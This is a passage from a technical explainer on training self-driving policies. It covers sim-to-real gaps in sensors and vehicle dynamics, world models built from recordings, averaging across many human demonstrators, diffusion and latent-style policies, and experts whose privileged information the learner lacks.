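Zhu and colleagues acknowledge that treating the features as a sum is a simplification. A second type of detector stores its assumptions explicitly, as 3D reference positions and a reference camera height, so the team could correct the geometry directly.

The temporal correction deals with the time between frames. The second detector estimates speed by dividing a vehicle's change of position by the time since the last update. If it was trained with updates every half second, a position error of 10 centimetres produces a speed error of 0.2 metres per second. If the new car updates the detector ten times a second, the same position error produces a speed error of 1 metre per second, and a parked van appears to move. The correction updates the detector's memory at the training interval, while the detector still reports vehicles in every frame. The first type of detector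 keeps a memory of past frames, so the correction selects entries spaced at the training interval, and the memory covers the same length of time as it did in training.

The full adaptation raised the score from 0.041 to 0.420 on the five-camera car, and Zhu and colleagues report consistent gains on three cars. They made the corrections without labelled images from the new cars. They needed such labels only to measure the result, and these came mainly from automatic processing of laser scans. A detector at 0.420 still makes many errors, and better detection does not by itself improve driving, so the study adapts a planner separately.

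The result also means that when a model trained in simulation fails on the road, the camera's height or frame rate may account for part of what looks like a difference between rendered and real images. Engineers can measure and correct both without making the simulator more realistic.

### How the vehicle responds

Perfect images do not help if the car responds differently to the same command. Take a car whose offset from the lane centre is y, and a policy that corrects 80% of the offset at each step. In a simulator where steering acts at once,

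yₜ₊₁ = yₜ − 0.8yₜ,

and an offset of 10 centimetres shrinks to 2 centimetres and then to less than half a centimetre. Now suppose that the real steering acts two steps late, or 0.2 seconds at ten steps a second:

yₜ₊₁ = yₜ − 0.8yₜ₋₂.

The car now swings 16 centimetres to the other side, then 22 centimetres back, and the swings keep growing. The policy receives the correct offset at every step and applies the correction that worked in training, but the same offset now requires a gentler correction, so this is a concept shift.

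One remedy is to have the policy output a physical quantity that means the same on any vehicle. In *Sim2Real-AD*, the policy chooses a speed and a curvature κ, which is 1 divided by the radius of the turn. A small program then computes the angle of the front wheels from the distance L between the axles:

δ = arctan(Lκ).

The simulated car has a wheelbase (L) of 2.875 metres and turns its wheels by up to 70 degrees, while the real vehicle, a Ford E-Transit van, has a wheelbase of 3.67 metres and a limit of 38.5 degrees. To follow a bend with a radius of 20 metres, the simulated car needs a wheel angle of about 8.2 degrees, or 12% of its maximum. The same fraction of the van's maximum is 4.5 degrees, which gives a radius of about 47 metres, so the van would run off the outside of the bend. If the policy outputs curvature instead, the program computes the correct angle for the van, 10.4 degrees.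 Huang and colleagues calibrated the van in about 30 minutes without retraining the policy.

In CARLA, success fell from 57% to 37% when the policy switched to curvature and speed, even though it still received exact drawings. Huang and colleagues blame the speed controller, which lagged behind the policy's commands, and the loss of fine control in tight turns.

### Fitting the simulator to the vehicle

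Engineers can also make the simulated vehicle behave more like the real one. Amano and Azumi (2026) did this in *Sim-to-Real Aware End-to-End Learning Environment for Micromobility* for the WHILL Model CR, a small wheelchair-type electric vehicle. It steers by turning its two driven rear wheels at different speeds, and its front wheels can also roll sideways. Simulators designed for cars do not reproduce this motion well.

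They drove the real vehicle through several manoeuvres and recorded its commands and its path. They then replayed the same commands in the simulator and adjusted 13 parameters θ, including friction, sideways damping and the centre of mass, to minimise

J(θ) = Σₖ √( (1/Tₖ) Σₜ ‖p_sim(t, θ) − p_real(t)‖² ).

Each term is the typical distance between the simulated and real positions over the Tₖ steps of manoeuvre k. An automatic search tried 500 sets of parameters on a straight line, a turn, a circle and an S-curve. The error fell from 0.853 to 0.111 metres on a figure-eight, which the search had not used.

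The fit on an unseen manoeuvre suggests that the search did more than overfit to four paths. But the parameters are corrections to the simulator, as Amano and Azumi describe them, rather than measurements of the vehicle. For example, the coefficient for sideways damping at the rear rose from 1 to almost 35. Amano and Azumi also estimated the real path from the rotation of the wheels, which gives a wrong position whenever a wheel slips, and they consider sideways slip the original simulator's main error. The true error could therefore be larger than 0.111 metres.

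They then trained a policy in a simulated copy of a corridor and ran it on the real vehicle without further training. The vehicle steered around a cardboard box at up to 0.3 metres per second, about a quarter of walking pace. They did not train a policy in the unfitted simulator for comparison, and at that speed such a policy might also have avoided the box. The study therefore shows that the fitted simulator is more accurate, but not how much that accuracy helped the policy.

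If engineers don't know exactly how a vehicle responds, they can randomise its response in the simulator, as they do with weather, but the results for driving are mixed. Osiński and colleagues set the simulator's steering delay and maximum steering angle to values measured on their car, and a policy trained with these values drove well. Two other versions, trained with random delays and steering strengths, drove worse on the road. A policy trained for both quick and slow steering may learn a compromise that suits neither. A policy with memory could in principle infer during the drive how the car steers, but their randomised version with memory did slightly worse than the one without. Osiński and colleagues suspect that the random ranges did not match the real car.

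### What the van's success shows

Using the drawing from above and the new controls, Huang and colleagues ran their policy on the van in Madison, Wisconsin, without training it on any real driving. It succeeded in 18 of 20 trials behind another vehicle, 16 of 20 around a parked obstacle and 15 of 20 at a stop sign with a pedestrian nearby. All trials took place on one day, and a safety system limited the van to 15 km/h. These scores are far higher than the 27% in CARLA because the road tests were much simpler, so they do not mean that the policy drove better on the road.

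A second policy, trained in simulation with a different reward, ran on the same van with the same drawings and controls and succeeded in 14, 5 and 2 of 20 trials. The first policy's reward included a penalty when a vision-language model, which relates images to text, detected a hazard such as a pedestrian crossing. Huang and colleagues attribute the difference in results to this penalty. Their explanation is plausible, but they trained each policy only once, and two training runs with the same reward can also produce policies that drive differently.

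Huang and colleagues also prove a bound on the reward that a policy can lose in the transfer. Most of it depends on δ, the total variation distance between the drawings in training and those on the road, which is 0 if the two distributions are identical and 1 if they never overlap. If R is the largest reward per step and each later step counts γ times as much as the one before, the term is

2Rδ / (1 − γ)².

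With their γ of 0.98, the bound is 5,000Rδ. If rewards lie between 0 and R, a whole drive can earn at most R/(1 − γ), or 50R. So once δ exceeds 0.01, the bound doesn't rule out the policy losing everything it could have earned. Simulated and real drawings are very unlikely to match that closely, so the trials are much better evidence than the theorem.

Closing the gap in sensors and controls does not widen the range of conditions the policy can handle. In four CARLA towns outside its training, the policy completed between 0 and 10% of the routes, as did the original policy with its exact drawings. Mistakes in training also carry over to the real car. Osiński and colleagues rewarded their policy for following straight lines between checkpoints, and on one bend the checkpoints were so far apart that the line crossed a kerb. The real car drove over the kerb at the same place.

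### How other road users behave

If simulated cyclists always ride in a straight line, a policy can pass them at half a metre throughout training without a collision. A real cyclist may swerve around a pothole and into the car's path. Better images and a better vehicle model would not prepare the policy for this, because the error is in how the simulated cyclists behave.

The early road tests largely avoided the problem of other traffic. Bewley and colleagues tested in Cambridge when the streets were free of it. Osiński and colleagues trained in a simulator with no moving vehicles or pedestrians, and told the safety driver to take over in any situation that looked risky. They measured success by the share of the distance that the car drove by itself, which therefore partly depends on how much traffic the car met.

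The simulated town in *Sim2Real-AD* is busier, with 20 each of cars, motorcycles, bicycles and pedestrians. The motorcycles follow at 2 metres and vary their speed by up to 30%, and the bicycles travel about 80% below the speed limit. Engineers chose these settings, though they are sensible ways to produce difficult encounters. The road trials involved only a few other people at a time, so they hardly tested whether the settings were right, and the bound has no term for the settings either.

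Recorded traffic reproduces how real drivers and cyclists moved, but it does not react to the policy. If the policy swerves towards a vehicle in the next lane, the simulator has to predict how that driver would have responded, because the recording does not show it.

### Simulators made from recordings

Recordings can also supply the images. Neural reconstruction fits a three-dimensional model of a street to recorded images and renders it from new positions, so the policy can leave the recorded path and still receive a realistic view. Goff, Hogan and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Drive from a World Model*, tried a simpler version at comma.ai, which develops the driver-assistance system openpilot. They estimated the distance to every pixel, moved the pixels to where they would appear from the new position, and filled in the gaps.

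The method works only within about 4 metres of the recorded position, and it handles headlights and reflections badly at night. It also distorts the image more as the simulated car moves further from the recorded path, and the distortion depends on the direction of the move. The policy could therefore learn an unexpected shortcut, using the distortion as a cue to steer back to the path, though this cue does not exist on a real road. To prevent this, Goff and colleagues added noise that limited the policy's image features to about 700 bits per frame, leaving less room for information about the distortion.

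They also trained a world model on up to 400,000 one-minute recordings, roughly 6,700 hours of driving. It generates the next frame from two seconds of video and the car's next position. During training of the policy, it also receives one second of video from later in the same recording, which serves as a goal. Wherever the policy has taken the simulated car, the world model can predict a path back to where the human driver ended up, and the policy learns to follow that path. The predicted path serves the same purpose as the expert's answers in DAgger.

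A separate vehicle model includes delayed steering and wind, so engineers can vary the car's response without retraining the world model. Goff and colleagues compared three ways of training the policy by testing the results in MetaDrive, a conventional simulator that none of the three had used for training.

| Training | Settled in the lane | Completed a lane change | Open-loop path error |
|---|---|---|---|
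| Imitation of recordings | 5 of 24 | 8 of 20 | 0.361 |
| Driving in shifted recordings | 24 of 24 | 20 of 20 | 0.369 |
| Driving in the world model | 24 of 24 | 19 of 20 | 0.394 |

The policy that best matched the recorded paths drove the worst, and the same was true of UrbanDriver on nuPlan. The world model had no advantage over shifted images in these tests, which covered only steering. It may be useful in situations that shifted images cannot show, such as large changes of speed or other drivers' reactions.

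A group of 500 openpilot users then drove with both policies trained in closed loop, making about 87,000 trips over two months. The system steered for 48% of the distance with the first policy and 52% with the second, while conventional cruise control handled the speed and the drivers had to supervise. These percentages show that people found the steering useful enough to leave on for about half the distance. They don't measure safety, because a driver who corrects the car in time interrupts the system's steering only briefly, which barely changes the percentage.

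### When to trust a world model

A world model can be accurate enough for training a policy but still unsuitable for testing one, because its errors would directly affect the test results. Some errors are acceptable in training if the finished policy then passes tests elsewhere, as comma.ai's did in MetaDrive and on the road.

The generated video must follow the car's commands. Goff and colleagues commanded a sideways move of half a metre in 1,500 simulated drives and used another network to estimate the car's position from the generated images. The car moved in the right direction, but not as far as commanded. A policy tested in such a simulator could drift towards a cyclist and appear to keep a safer distance than it would on the road. The position estimates have an average error of about 16 centimetres for lane lines on real video. Averaging over 1,500 drives removes random errors, but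 not a consistent bias.

The video must also stay accurate over time. A world model generates each frame from frames it has already generated, so its errors can compound as a policy's do. Goff and colleagues found it essential to add noise to past frames in training, which reduced this compounding by teaching the model to continue from imperfect frames.

Goff and colleagues' use of the later second of video creates a more serious problem for testing. In one example, the later video shows the car beyond a traffic light, and the world model turns the light green so that the car can get there. This is harmless when teaching the policy to return to its lane, but in a safety test it would tend to prevent the consequences of the policy's mistakes. If the recorded driver passed a cyclist safely, a simulation that must end in the same place is less likely to show a collision. A world model for testing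 must therefore run without information about the future, and its simulated road users must react to the car as people would. Goff and colleagues measured image quality and the car's motion, but not these reactions.

The most direct way to check a simulator is to run several policies both in it and on the road and compare the results. Osiński and colleagues did this with CARLA and found that, among policies that drove reasonably well, simulator scores were a poor guide to performance on the road. A world model with more realistic images might predict road performance better, but realism alone isn't enough to show that it does. Waymo announced its World Model in February 2026 without benchmark results, so people outside the company have no such comparison to judge it by.

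## One expert and many drivers

Even a perfect simulator would not remove the difference between one demonstrator and many. Engineers could train the policy on human logs instead of PDM-Lite's driving, but data from many unlabelled drivers creates difficulties that data from a single expert does not.

Let d stand for a driver. Aggregated human data then have the form

π(a|o) = Σ_d p(d|o) · π_d(a|o).

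Here π_d(a|o) is the probability that driver d takes action a after observation o, and p(d|o) is driver d's share of the moments in the log that look like o. This share depends on the observation. Patient drivers may make up 40% of those coming up behind a cyclist but hardly any of those halfway past one. With a single expert, the sum has only one term. Mixing that expert's driving into human logs adds another driver to the sum, often with a large share. Nguyen and colleagues avoided this by withholding their expert's paths. SimScale's pseudo-experts, which supply actions where no human drove, also add a driver to the sum.

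### How drivers differ

Drivers sometimes choose between equally good actions. A driver who turns onto a road with two free lanes may take either, and the same person may take the left one today and the right one tomorrow. A policy needs to pick one lane and stay with it.

Driving style is more lasting. Throughout a drive, some people stay far behind the car in front and others follow it closely. A policy can adopt any reasonable style, but it should not change style every few seconds.

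Drivers also differ in skill and in how closely they obey the rules. Some pass cyclists too closely or run red lights, and a policy should never copy those actions. But the mixture formula weights actions only by how often they occur. If most drivers in the log exceed the speed limit, a policy that matches the log will usually exceed it too.

Gao, Xu and colleagues (2018), in *Reinforcement Learning from Imperfect Demonstrations*, point out that driving varies both between people and within one person. In a racing game, a cautious player slows down before a U-turn and an aggressive one does not. A single player may also turn at an intersection on one lap and go straight on the next.

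If the log contains only one encounter per driver, it cannot separate these two sources. Suppose that 60% of drivers pass a cyclist and 40% wait. It may be that 60% of people always pass, or that everyone passes 60% of the time. The spread of actions after an observation splits into two parts:

Var(a|o) = E_d[Var(a|o, d)] + Var_d(E[a|o, d]).

The first term is the variation within each driver and the second is the variation between drivers. The log shows only their sum. To separate them, researchers need several encounters that they know involve the same driver.

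### The average of two safe choices

Suppose that the 60% who pass move 1.5 metres to the side, and the 40% who wait do not move sideways. A policy trained with squared error outputs a single offset c, and its average error is

0.6(c − 1.5)² + 0.4c² = 0.54 + (c − 0.9)².

The error is smallest at 0.9 metres, a path that nobody drove. It is 0.54 m² there, compared with 0.90 m² for always passing and 1.35 m² for always waiting. If a car going straight on would overlap the cyclist by half a metre, the drivers who passed left a gap of one metre, while the average path leaves 40 centimetres. With that gap, a small swerve by the cyclist could cause a collision.

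The same training also averages the drivers' speeds. If the passing drivers travel at 40 km/h and the waiting ones at 15, the policy travels at 30. It approaches the cyclist too fast to wait behind, and it moves over, but not far enough to pass safely.

Training a single-expert policy further on aggregated data can therefore make it more dangerous while its training error falls. If the expert always passed at 1.5 metres, the policy starts with an error of 0.90 on the human logs. Each step that lowers this error moves the car closer to the cyclist, until the error reaches 0.54 at an offset of 0.9 metres. A test that measures distance from human paths would show the same improvement.

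Averaging is often harmless. If some drivers pass at 1.4 metres and others at 1.6, a pass at 1.5 is fine. Averaging does damage when the choices are far apart and the space between them is unsafe. In the example where 40% of drivers waited, training with absolute error instead of squared error avoids the average, because the best single offset is then the median, 1.5 metres. But the policy then always passes, and the drivers who waited have no influence on it. Machado and Antonelo (2026) note in *Diffusion-2BC* that a neural network trained with squared error can also end up at just one of the choices.

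### When the driver changes at every step

A policy could avoid the average by choosing at random, passing with probability 0.6 and waiting with probability 0.4. If it makes this choice afresh at every step, ten times a second, the chance that it makes the same choice throughout one second is

0.6¹⁰ + 0.4¹⁰ ≈ 0.006,

or about 0.6%. In nearly every other case the car starts to pull out, falls back and pulls out again. Every single action is one that a human driver might have taken, but no human driver would have taken them in that order.

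The reason is that each recorded drive had one driver from beginning to end. Ignoring for now how the shares change during a drive, the probability of a whole sequence of actions in the log is

Σ_d p(d) · Πₜ π_d(aₜ|oₜ),

whereas a policy that chooses afresh at each step produces the sequence with probability

Πₜ Σ_d p(d) · π_d(aₜ|oₜ).

One driver produces every step of a logged drive. The policy in effect samples a driver again at each step, because the driver is a hidden variable that the policy does not carry from one step to the next.

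However, the car's recent motion often reveals the choice it has already made. Suppose that half a second after the choice, 90% of the passing drivers have moved over by 30 centimetres, and only 5% of the waiting drivers have drifted that far. When the policy finds itself 30 centimetres over, the probability that it is in the middle of a pass is

0.6 · 0.9 / (0.6 · 0.9 + 0.4 · 0.05) ≈ 0.96.

The policy should then continue the pass with probability 0.96 instead of 0.6, and this probability rises as the car moves further over. This is why p(d|o) depends on o, and why many policies receive the car's recent positions as well as the current camera image.

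Recent motion helps less at the start of a manoeuvre, before there is any motion to observe. It also reveals little about a driver's style until a situation brings that style out, since patient and hurried drivers may look the same on an empty street. A network can also come to rely too much on recent motion. In ChauffeurNet, Bansal and colleagues guarded against this danger at stop signs.

### Experiments with mixed demonstrators

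Gao and colleagues recorded about 150,000 steps from three non-expert players, who each drove for three hours in TORCS, an open-source racing game. Behaviour cloning on these steps performed much worse than two methods that also learned from a score for each step. This is only weak evidence that mixed demonstrations harm imitation, because the study did not include training on the same amount of driving by one player. The poor result could have come from differences between the players, from their mistakes, or from the compounding errors that affect cloning even with a single expert.

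Another of their tests comes closer to isolating the effect of skill. A single trained agent supplied the demonstrations, and a program replaced some of its actions with the ones the agent itself rated worst. The team made three such datasets, with 30%, 50% and 80% of the data corrupted. Behaviour cloning performed much worse on them, while the method that learned from scores still performed well. Real drivers seldom choose the worst possible action, so the test exaggerates the effect of poor driving, but it shows that mistakes in the demonstrations can seriously harm performance even with only one demonstrator.

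*Learning a Multi-Modal Policy via Imitating Demonstrations with Mixed Behaviors* (Hsiao, Kuo and Sun, 2019) tested the reverse case, in which the demonstrators are all skilled but do different things. A simulated robot arm had to reach one of four targets, and a trained expert supplied 600 demonstrations for each. Behaviour cloning on the mixed set, without target labels, succeeded in 33% of 400 tests. The same kind of policy succeeded in 100% when each demonstration was labelled with its target. A third version, which sorted the demonstrations into four categories without labels, succeeded in 98%.

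The unlabelled policy reached one target in 98 of 100 tests and the other three in 18, 6 and 11, so it had mostly settled on a single target rather than averaging them. The comparison is somewhat unfair, because the experimenters could tell only the other two policies which target to reach. Settling on one good choice would be acceptable for a car that only has to get past a cyclist safely.

*What Matters in Learning from Offline Human Demonstrations for Robot Manipulation* (Mandlekar et al., 2021), better known as robomimic, compares policies trained on robot-arm demonstrations from one proficient operator with policies trained on demonstrations from six operators of varying skill. On the harder tasks, the policies trained on the mixed set generally did worse. But the number of operators and their average skill changed together, so the comparison does not show how much of the drop in performance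 came from variety alone.

### Policies that allow several answers

A policy can output a distribution over actions instead of a single action. The simplest way is to divide the possible offsets into bins and predict a probability for each bin. The policy can then give 60% to the bin around 1.5 metres, 40% to the bin around zero and 0% to the bins between them. Bins limit precision, though, and if steering and acceleration have separate bins, the policy may combine one driver's steering with another's acceleration.

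Diffusion policies avoid bins. During training, a program takes an action a₀ from the log and adds random noise to it:

aₜ = √ᾱₜ · a₀ + √(1 − ᾱₜ) · ε.

Here t is the noise level, not the time in the drive, and ε is drawn from a standard normal distribution. As t rises, ᾱₜ falls, so the noise gradually hides the action. A network learns to predict ε from the observation, the noisy action and t. To drive, the policy starts from pure noise and repeatedly removes part of the noise that the network predicts, until an action remains.

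Although the network trains with squared error, it produces the average only while there is a lot of noise. Suppose the noisy offset is 0.9 metres, ignoring for simplicity the factor that shrinks a₀. If the noise has a standard deviation of 3 metres, the noisy value gives almost no information about the original action, and the best estimate is 0.91 metres, close to the average. If the standard deviation is 0.3 metres, there is a 95% probability that the value came from a passing driver, and the best estimate is 1.42 metres. As the noise shrinks, the estimate moves from the average towards a choice that people made, either a pass or a wait depending on the starting noise.

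Machado and Antonelo first tested this on toy images with up to five shapes, where pointing at any of the shapes counted as correct. On average, a network trained with squared error missed the nearest shape by 4.02 units, while a diffusion policy missed it by 0.68.

Their test in CARLA was harder. A control program drove 34 routes through one town. The policies learned from overhead drawings of the road without being told the route, so the same drawing of an intersection could be paired with a left turn, a right turn or neither. They compared a squared-error policy, a diffusion policy and their own method, Diffusion-2BC. Diffusion-2BC trains both kinds of policy on a shared image network, then discards the squared-error policy before driving.

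| Training | Mean distance in the training town | Mean distance in a new town |
|---|---|---|
| Squared error | 125 | 71 |
| Diffusion | 52 | 166 |
| Diffusion-2BC | 305 | 384 |

Distances are in simulator units, not metres. The squared-error policy took the same path every time it started from the same place. Plain diffusion was much less consistent, and at some stages of training it covered 4.5 units on one drive and 365 on another. It did worse than squared error in the training town, so being able to represent several choices was not enough to produce good driving. One possible reason is that the diffusion policy draws new noise at every step and can switch between turns. Machado and Antonelo instead suspected that the network was not learning useful enough features from the images, which their combined method was meant to correct.

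These averages come from at most two trained models per method, each driven five times from a single starting point. Machado and Antonelo also picked the best of about 70 stages of training for each method in the first town. The large differences are hard to dismiss, but they are less precise than they appear. At the best stage in the new town, the combined method's drives mostly followed the same loop, and the clearest examples of different routes came from stages that Machado and Antonelo selected to show that variety.

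In another test, the policies received the route, which removed the ambiguity at intersections. Policies trained with squared error still drove for only 83% of the allotted time on average before an infraction ended the drive, compared with 100% for both diffusion methods. Diffusion must therefore have some advantage besides its ability to represent several choices. However, computing an action on a desktop graphics card took about 0.32 seconds with diffusion and 0.05 seconds with squared error, so a diffusion policy would need faster hardware or fewer noise-removal steps to control a car that acts ten times a second.

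All 34 routes came from one program, so the experiment concerns choices between equally good actions, not differences between people. A diffusion policy trained on many people would also need to keep to one style. It can draw a path several seconds long instead of a single action, and follow it for a while before drawing another. In the cyclist example, drawing twice during the pass instead of ten times raises the chance of a consistent choice from 0.6% to 52%, even if the policy doesn't use recent motion. But a car that follows each path for longer reacts later when the cyclist swerves.

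A diffusion policy still learns the bad driving in its data. If 5% of the drivers in the log pass dangerously, a policy that reproduces the log perfectly will pass dangerously in 5% of its encounters.

### Giving each drive a style

The most direct way to keep a policy consistent is to give it an extra input z that represents the driving style and stays fixed during a drive. Researchers call z a latent variable because nobody recorded the style, so training has to infer it.

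Morton and Kochenderfer (2017), in *Simultaneous Policy Learning and Latent State Inference for Imitating Driver Behavior*, trained two networks together. An encoder reads five seconds of a vehicle's driving and compresses them into two numbers, z. The policy receives z along with the current surroundings s and predicts the driver's action. Training minimises

−(1/T) Σₜ log π(aₜ|sₜ, z) + λ · D_KL(q(z|drive) ‖ p(z)).

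The first part is small when z helps the policy predict what the driver did. The second part measures how far the encoder's distribution q is from a standard normal distribution p. It keeps the codes within a known range, so engineers can later draw new codes from that range.

A car-following program generated the data using four groups of settings. Aggressive drivers had a preferred speed of 30 metres per second and a preferred gap of a quarter of a second behind the car in front, while passive drivers had 10 metres per second and 1.75 seconds. Tailgaters were slow but followed closely, and speeders were fast but kept their distance. The encoder placed the four groups in largely separate regions, although it was not given the number of groups or the group each vehicle belonged to. When Morton and Kochenderfer set z by hand, simulated vehicles that started at about 20 metres per second ended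 up near the preferred speed of the corresponding group.

They also compared the policy with z to a policy with memory, which received the previous five seconds of driving. The policy with memory predicted speed less accurately over longer periods. However, the encoder had received the five seconds of driving that the policy with z then had to reproduce, so it had some information about the future. The comparison therefore shows that knowing the style is useful, but not that a car could infer it in time.

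Burn-InfoGAIL removes this advantage. Bhattacharyya, Wulfe and colleagues (2020) describe it in *Modeling Human Driving Behavior through Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning*. In the basic method, GAIL, the policy drives in a simulator while another network is trained to distinguish its driving from the expert's. The policy is rewarded when that network classifies its driving as the expert's. As in DriveMLP, driving during training also teaches the policy to recover from its own errors. But the reward doesn't require the policy to keep different driving styles separate.

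An extension called InfoGAIL draws a style z at the start of each drive and adds a reward if yet another network can work out z from the driving τ that follows. This raises the mutual information

I(z; τ) = H(z) − H(z|τ),

where H measures uncertainty. With four equally common styles, H(z) is 2 bits. If the policy ignores z, its driving reveals nothing about the style and the mutual information is zero. If every style is recognisable, it is the full 2 bits. Burn-InfoGAIL changes only where z comes from. Instead of drawing it at random, it infers z from the recorded driving just before the policy takes over, so the car continues in the style of the person it replaces.

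The test used the same four kinds of simulated driver on an oval track. Over 30 seconds, Burn-InfoGAIL stayed closest to the recorded speeds and positions. Plain GAIL preserved the differences in style for about 10 seconds, then drifted towards average driving. Morton and Kochenderfer's policy, trained without driving in the simulator, kept an appropriate speed but eventually left the road. Knowing a driver's style therefore does not prevent errors from compounding, and a policy trained in a simulator may still lose that style.

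In both studies, engineers had put the four styles into the data, so the correct grouping was known. With human drivers, nobody knows how many styles there are or whether they form separate groups. Hsiao and colleagues tested their method with too few and too many categories on simulated driving at three speeds. With two categories, it grouped similar speeds together, and with four it found all three speeds but split one of them. Too many categories are therefore less harmful than too few, at least when the groups are as distinct as these.

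### Styles in recordings of real traffic

Kujanpää, Baimukashev and colleagues (2025), in *Discrete Contrastive Learning for Diffusion Policies in Autonomous Driving*, looked for styles in NGSIM, a set of recordings of thousands of vehicles at four American locations. They did not know who the drivers were, but they knew which pieces of driving came from the same vehicle. Their method, DSDP, takes two short pieces x and y₊ from one vehicle and other pieces y from different vehicles, and trains a network to minimise

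−log [ f(x, y₊) / Σ_y f(x, y) ],

where f measures similarity and the sum includes y₊. The network gives similar codes to pieces from the same vehicle and different codes to pieces from different ones. It then reduces each code to eight plus or minus signs, so there are 2⁸ = 256 possible styles. At the start of a simulated drive, the method infers a style from the first half second and keeps it fixed. A diffusion policy uses this style to choose the acceleration. Steering is not part of the task, because the vehicle only has to follow the one in front.

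The crash rates below come from 20-second simulated drives and are averaged over the four locations. Similarity to human driving, where higher is better, combines how typical the simulated driving is with how much of the variety in human driving it covers.

| Policy | Crashes | Similarity to human driving |
|---|---|---|
| DSDP, style inferred and fixed | 4.0% | 0.404 |
| DSDP, style chosen at random | 7.2% | 0.372 |
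| Diffusion, with the first half second as input | 6.3% | 0.376 |
| Diffusion, without it | 6.4% | 0.374 |
| Squared error | 6.5% | 0.370 |
| Rule-based car following | 0.0% | 0.045 |

The third and fourth rows test the argument that recent motion reveals the driver. Giving one of two identically designed diffusion policies the first half second of motion made almost no difference. The same half second helped considerably when the method first turned it into a style. The recent motion therefore contained information about the driver that the ordinary policy did not learn to use.

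Diffusion did only slightly better than squared error. This fits the cyclist example, because averaging is harmful only when the choices are far apart. When a driver is following another car, any acceleration between two reasonable ones is usually reasonable too. The difference might be larger in a test with steering and lane changes.

The rule-based driver comes closest to PDM-Lite's position as a single simulated expert. It never crashed, but its driving bore almost no resemblance to the recordings. The test made crashes easier to avoid, since the surrounding vehicles followed the same kind of rule, which avoids collisions by design. Kujanpää and colleagues tried settings based on published driving styles and settings fitted to individual drivers in the data, but neither brought it closer to human driving. The two versions have exactly the same scores at every location, which is surprising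 given their different settings, so the precise value of 0.045 deserves some caution. Still, the difference from the learned policies is very large, which suggests that engineers cannot turn one program into a population of drivers just by varying a few numbers.

The 256 codes may not be driving styles in the everyday sense. Two pieces of driving by the same vehicle share a driver, a stretch of road and the traffic on it, so the codes may partly describe how congested the road was. Crashes rose from 4.0% to 5.3% when training used four-second pieces instead of half-second ones, although a lasting habit should be easier to recognise in a longer piece. A code for the traffic would still make the simulation more realistic, but it could not be carried over to the same driver on another road.

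A style variable does not remove the other differences either. If two equally good choices remain within one style, the policy still needs an output that can represent both. Morton and Kochenderfer's policy predicts a single bell curve for each action, so it would centre the curve between the two choices. Reckless driving also becomes one of the styles, so someone has to decide which values of z a real car may use.

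### Choosing which driving to copy

Engineers can remove bad driving from the data before training. If a filter keeps an action with probability k(a, o), the remaining data follow a distribution proportional to π(a|o) · k(a, o). Suppose that 10 of the 60 drivers who passed the cyclist forced oncoming traffic to brake, and the filter deletes their data. Of the remaining 90 drivers, 50 passed and 40 waited. The data still mix passing with waiting, and the squared-error path moves from 0.9 to 0.83 metres, slightly closer to the cyclist.

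Engineers could also keep only the patient drivers. The policy would then be consistent, but it would be as narrow as one trained on a single expert, and the engineers would have discarded 60% of their data. Filters can also remove useful situations. A filter that discards every drive with hard braking removes careful drivers who braked for a child along with careless drivers, so the policy never learns to brake for a child.

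The right filter depends on what the policy is for. A policy that controls a car should not tailgate, but one that simulates other drivers should tailgate as often as real people do, so that the car under test is exposed to it. Kujanpää and colleagues developed their method for simulating other drivers.

Instead of deleting bad examples, a method can learn from them if it has a score for each step. Gao and colleagues' Normalized Actor-Critic estimates a value Q(s, a), the total future reward after taking action a in situation s, and chooses actions with probability

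π(a|s) = exp(Q(s, a)/α) / Σ_b exp(Q(s, b)/α),

where b runs over all the available actions and α sets how much the policy varies. With α = 1 and values of 2 for a safe pass, 1 for waiting and −5 for forcing a way through, the probabilities are 73%, 27% and less than 0.1%. It no longer matters directly how many people in the log forced their way through. For actions that nobody demonstrated, the training keeps the values from rising, so the policy stays with what people did until it has evidence for something better.

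Gao and colleagues used a small grid world with two routes to a goal and gave demonstrations of only the longer one. Their method then found the shorter route through trial and error, while another method, which kept an imitation term in its loss, continued to take the longer route. On the recordings of the three TORCS players, this other method started better and then fell behind, possibly for the same reason. But Gao and colleagues' method needs a reward for every recorded step. They computed it from the speed, position and damage supplied by the game. Logs of real driving don't include a reward, so engineers have to define one.

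Li, Xiong and colleagues (2025), in *ReCogDrive*, used a driving benchmark's own score as the reward. They argue that imitation leads planners towards averaged paths when several human paths fit a scene, and that even a diffusion planner trained by imitation still often collides or leaves the road. They illustrate the averaging with a turn at an intersection but do not measure how often it happens. Their remedy is to let the planner propose G different paths for a scene and have NAVSIM's simulator give each one a score r. The advantage of path i is

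Âᵢ = (rᵢ − mean of r) / (standard deviation of r).

Training makes paths with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. Suppose the planner proposes two passes that score 0.9 and 0.8, a wait that scores 0.7, and an averaged path that hits the cyclist and scores 0. The advantages are about 0.85, 0.57, 0.28 and −1.70, so training mainly makes the colliding path less likely. An extra imitation term keeps the planner from moving too far from its initial version.

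On NAVSIM's test scenes, the score rose from 86.8 to 89.6 out of 100. The subscore for staying on the drivable area rose from 95.1 to 97.8 and the one for progress rose from 81.1 to 83.5, while the one for collisions hardly changed, from 98.3 to 98.2. Some improvement was to be expected because the planner trained on the same kind of score that the test used. The gain also does not prove that averaging was the problem, since a planner can leave the road for other reasons.

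The reward also changes which acceptable choices the planner keeps making. NAVSIM's score includes progress, so a safe pass can score higher than a safe wait, as in the example. With enough training, the planner may stop waiting behind cyclists altogether, although 40% of the drivers in the log preferred to wait.

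## Experts who know more than the learner

Copying an expert with a single, safe style can still be dangerous if the expert has information the learner lacks. Privileged experts such as PDM-Lite have such information because they act on the simulator's exact state. The imitation gap is the loss that arises when a learner copies such an expert's actions without the information they were based on.

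*IGDrivSim* (Grislain, Vuorio and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes the observations the expert acts on, O_E(s), from those the learner acts on, O_L(s), where s is the full state of the scene. Copying fails when the expert's policy is best for a driver who observes O_E(s) but not for one who observes only O_L(s).

### A pedestrian behind a van

Suppose a car approaches a parked van at 40 km/h, and on one approach in a hundred a pedestrian is about to step out from behind it. PDM-Lite receives the positions of hidden pedestrians, so it brakes on that approach and keeps its speed on the other 99. The learner gets the same image of a van every time, and 99 of the 100 training actions are to keep its speed, so it learns to do that.

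If the car reacts within half a second and then brakes at 7 metres per second squared, the distance it needs to stop from a speed of v metres per second is

d = 0.5v + v²/14.

The car needs 14 metres to stop from 40 km/h and 5 metres from 20 km/h. If a pedestrian steps out 10 metres ahead, the learner hits them at 40 km/h, but a car travelling at 20 km/h would stop in time. A careful driver with the learner's view would slow down at every van that could hide a pedestrian. The expert never demonstrates this, because it doesn't slow down for a van with nobody behind it.

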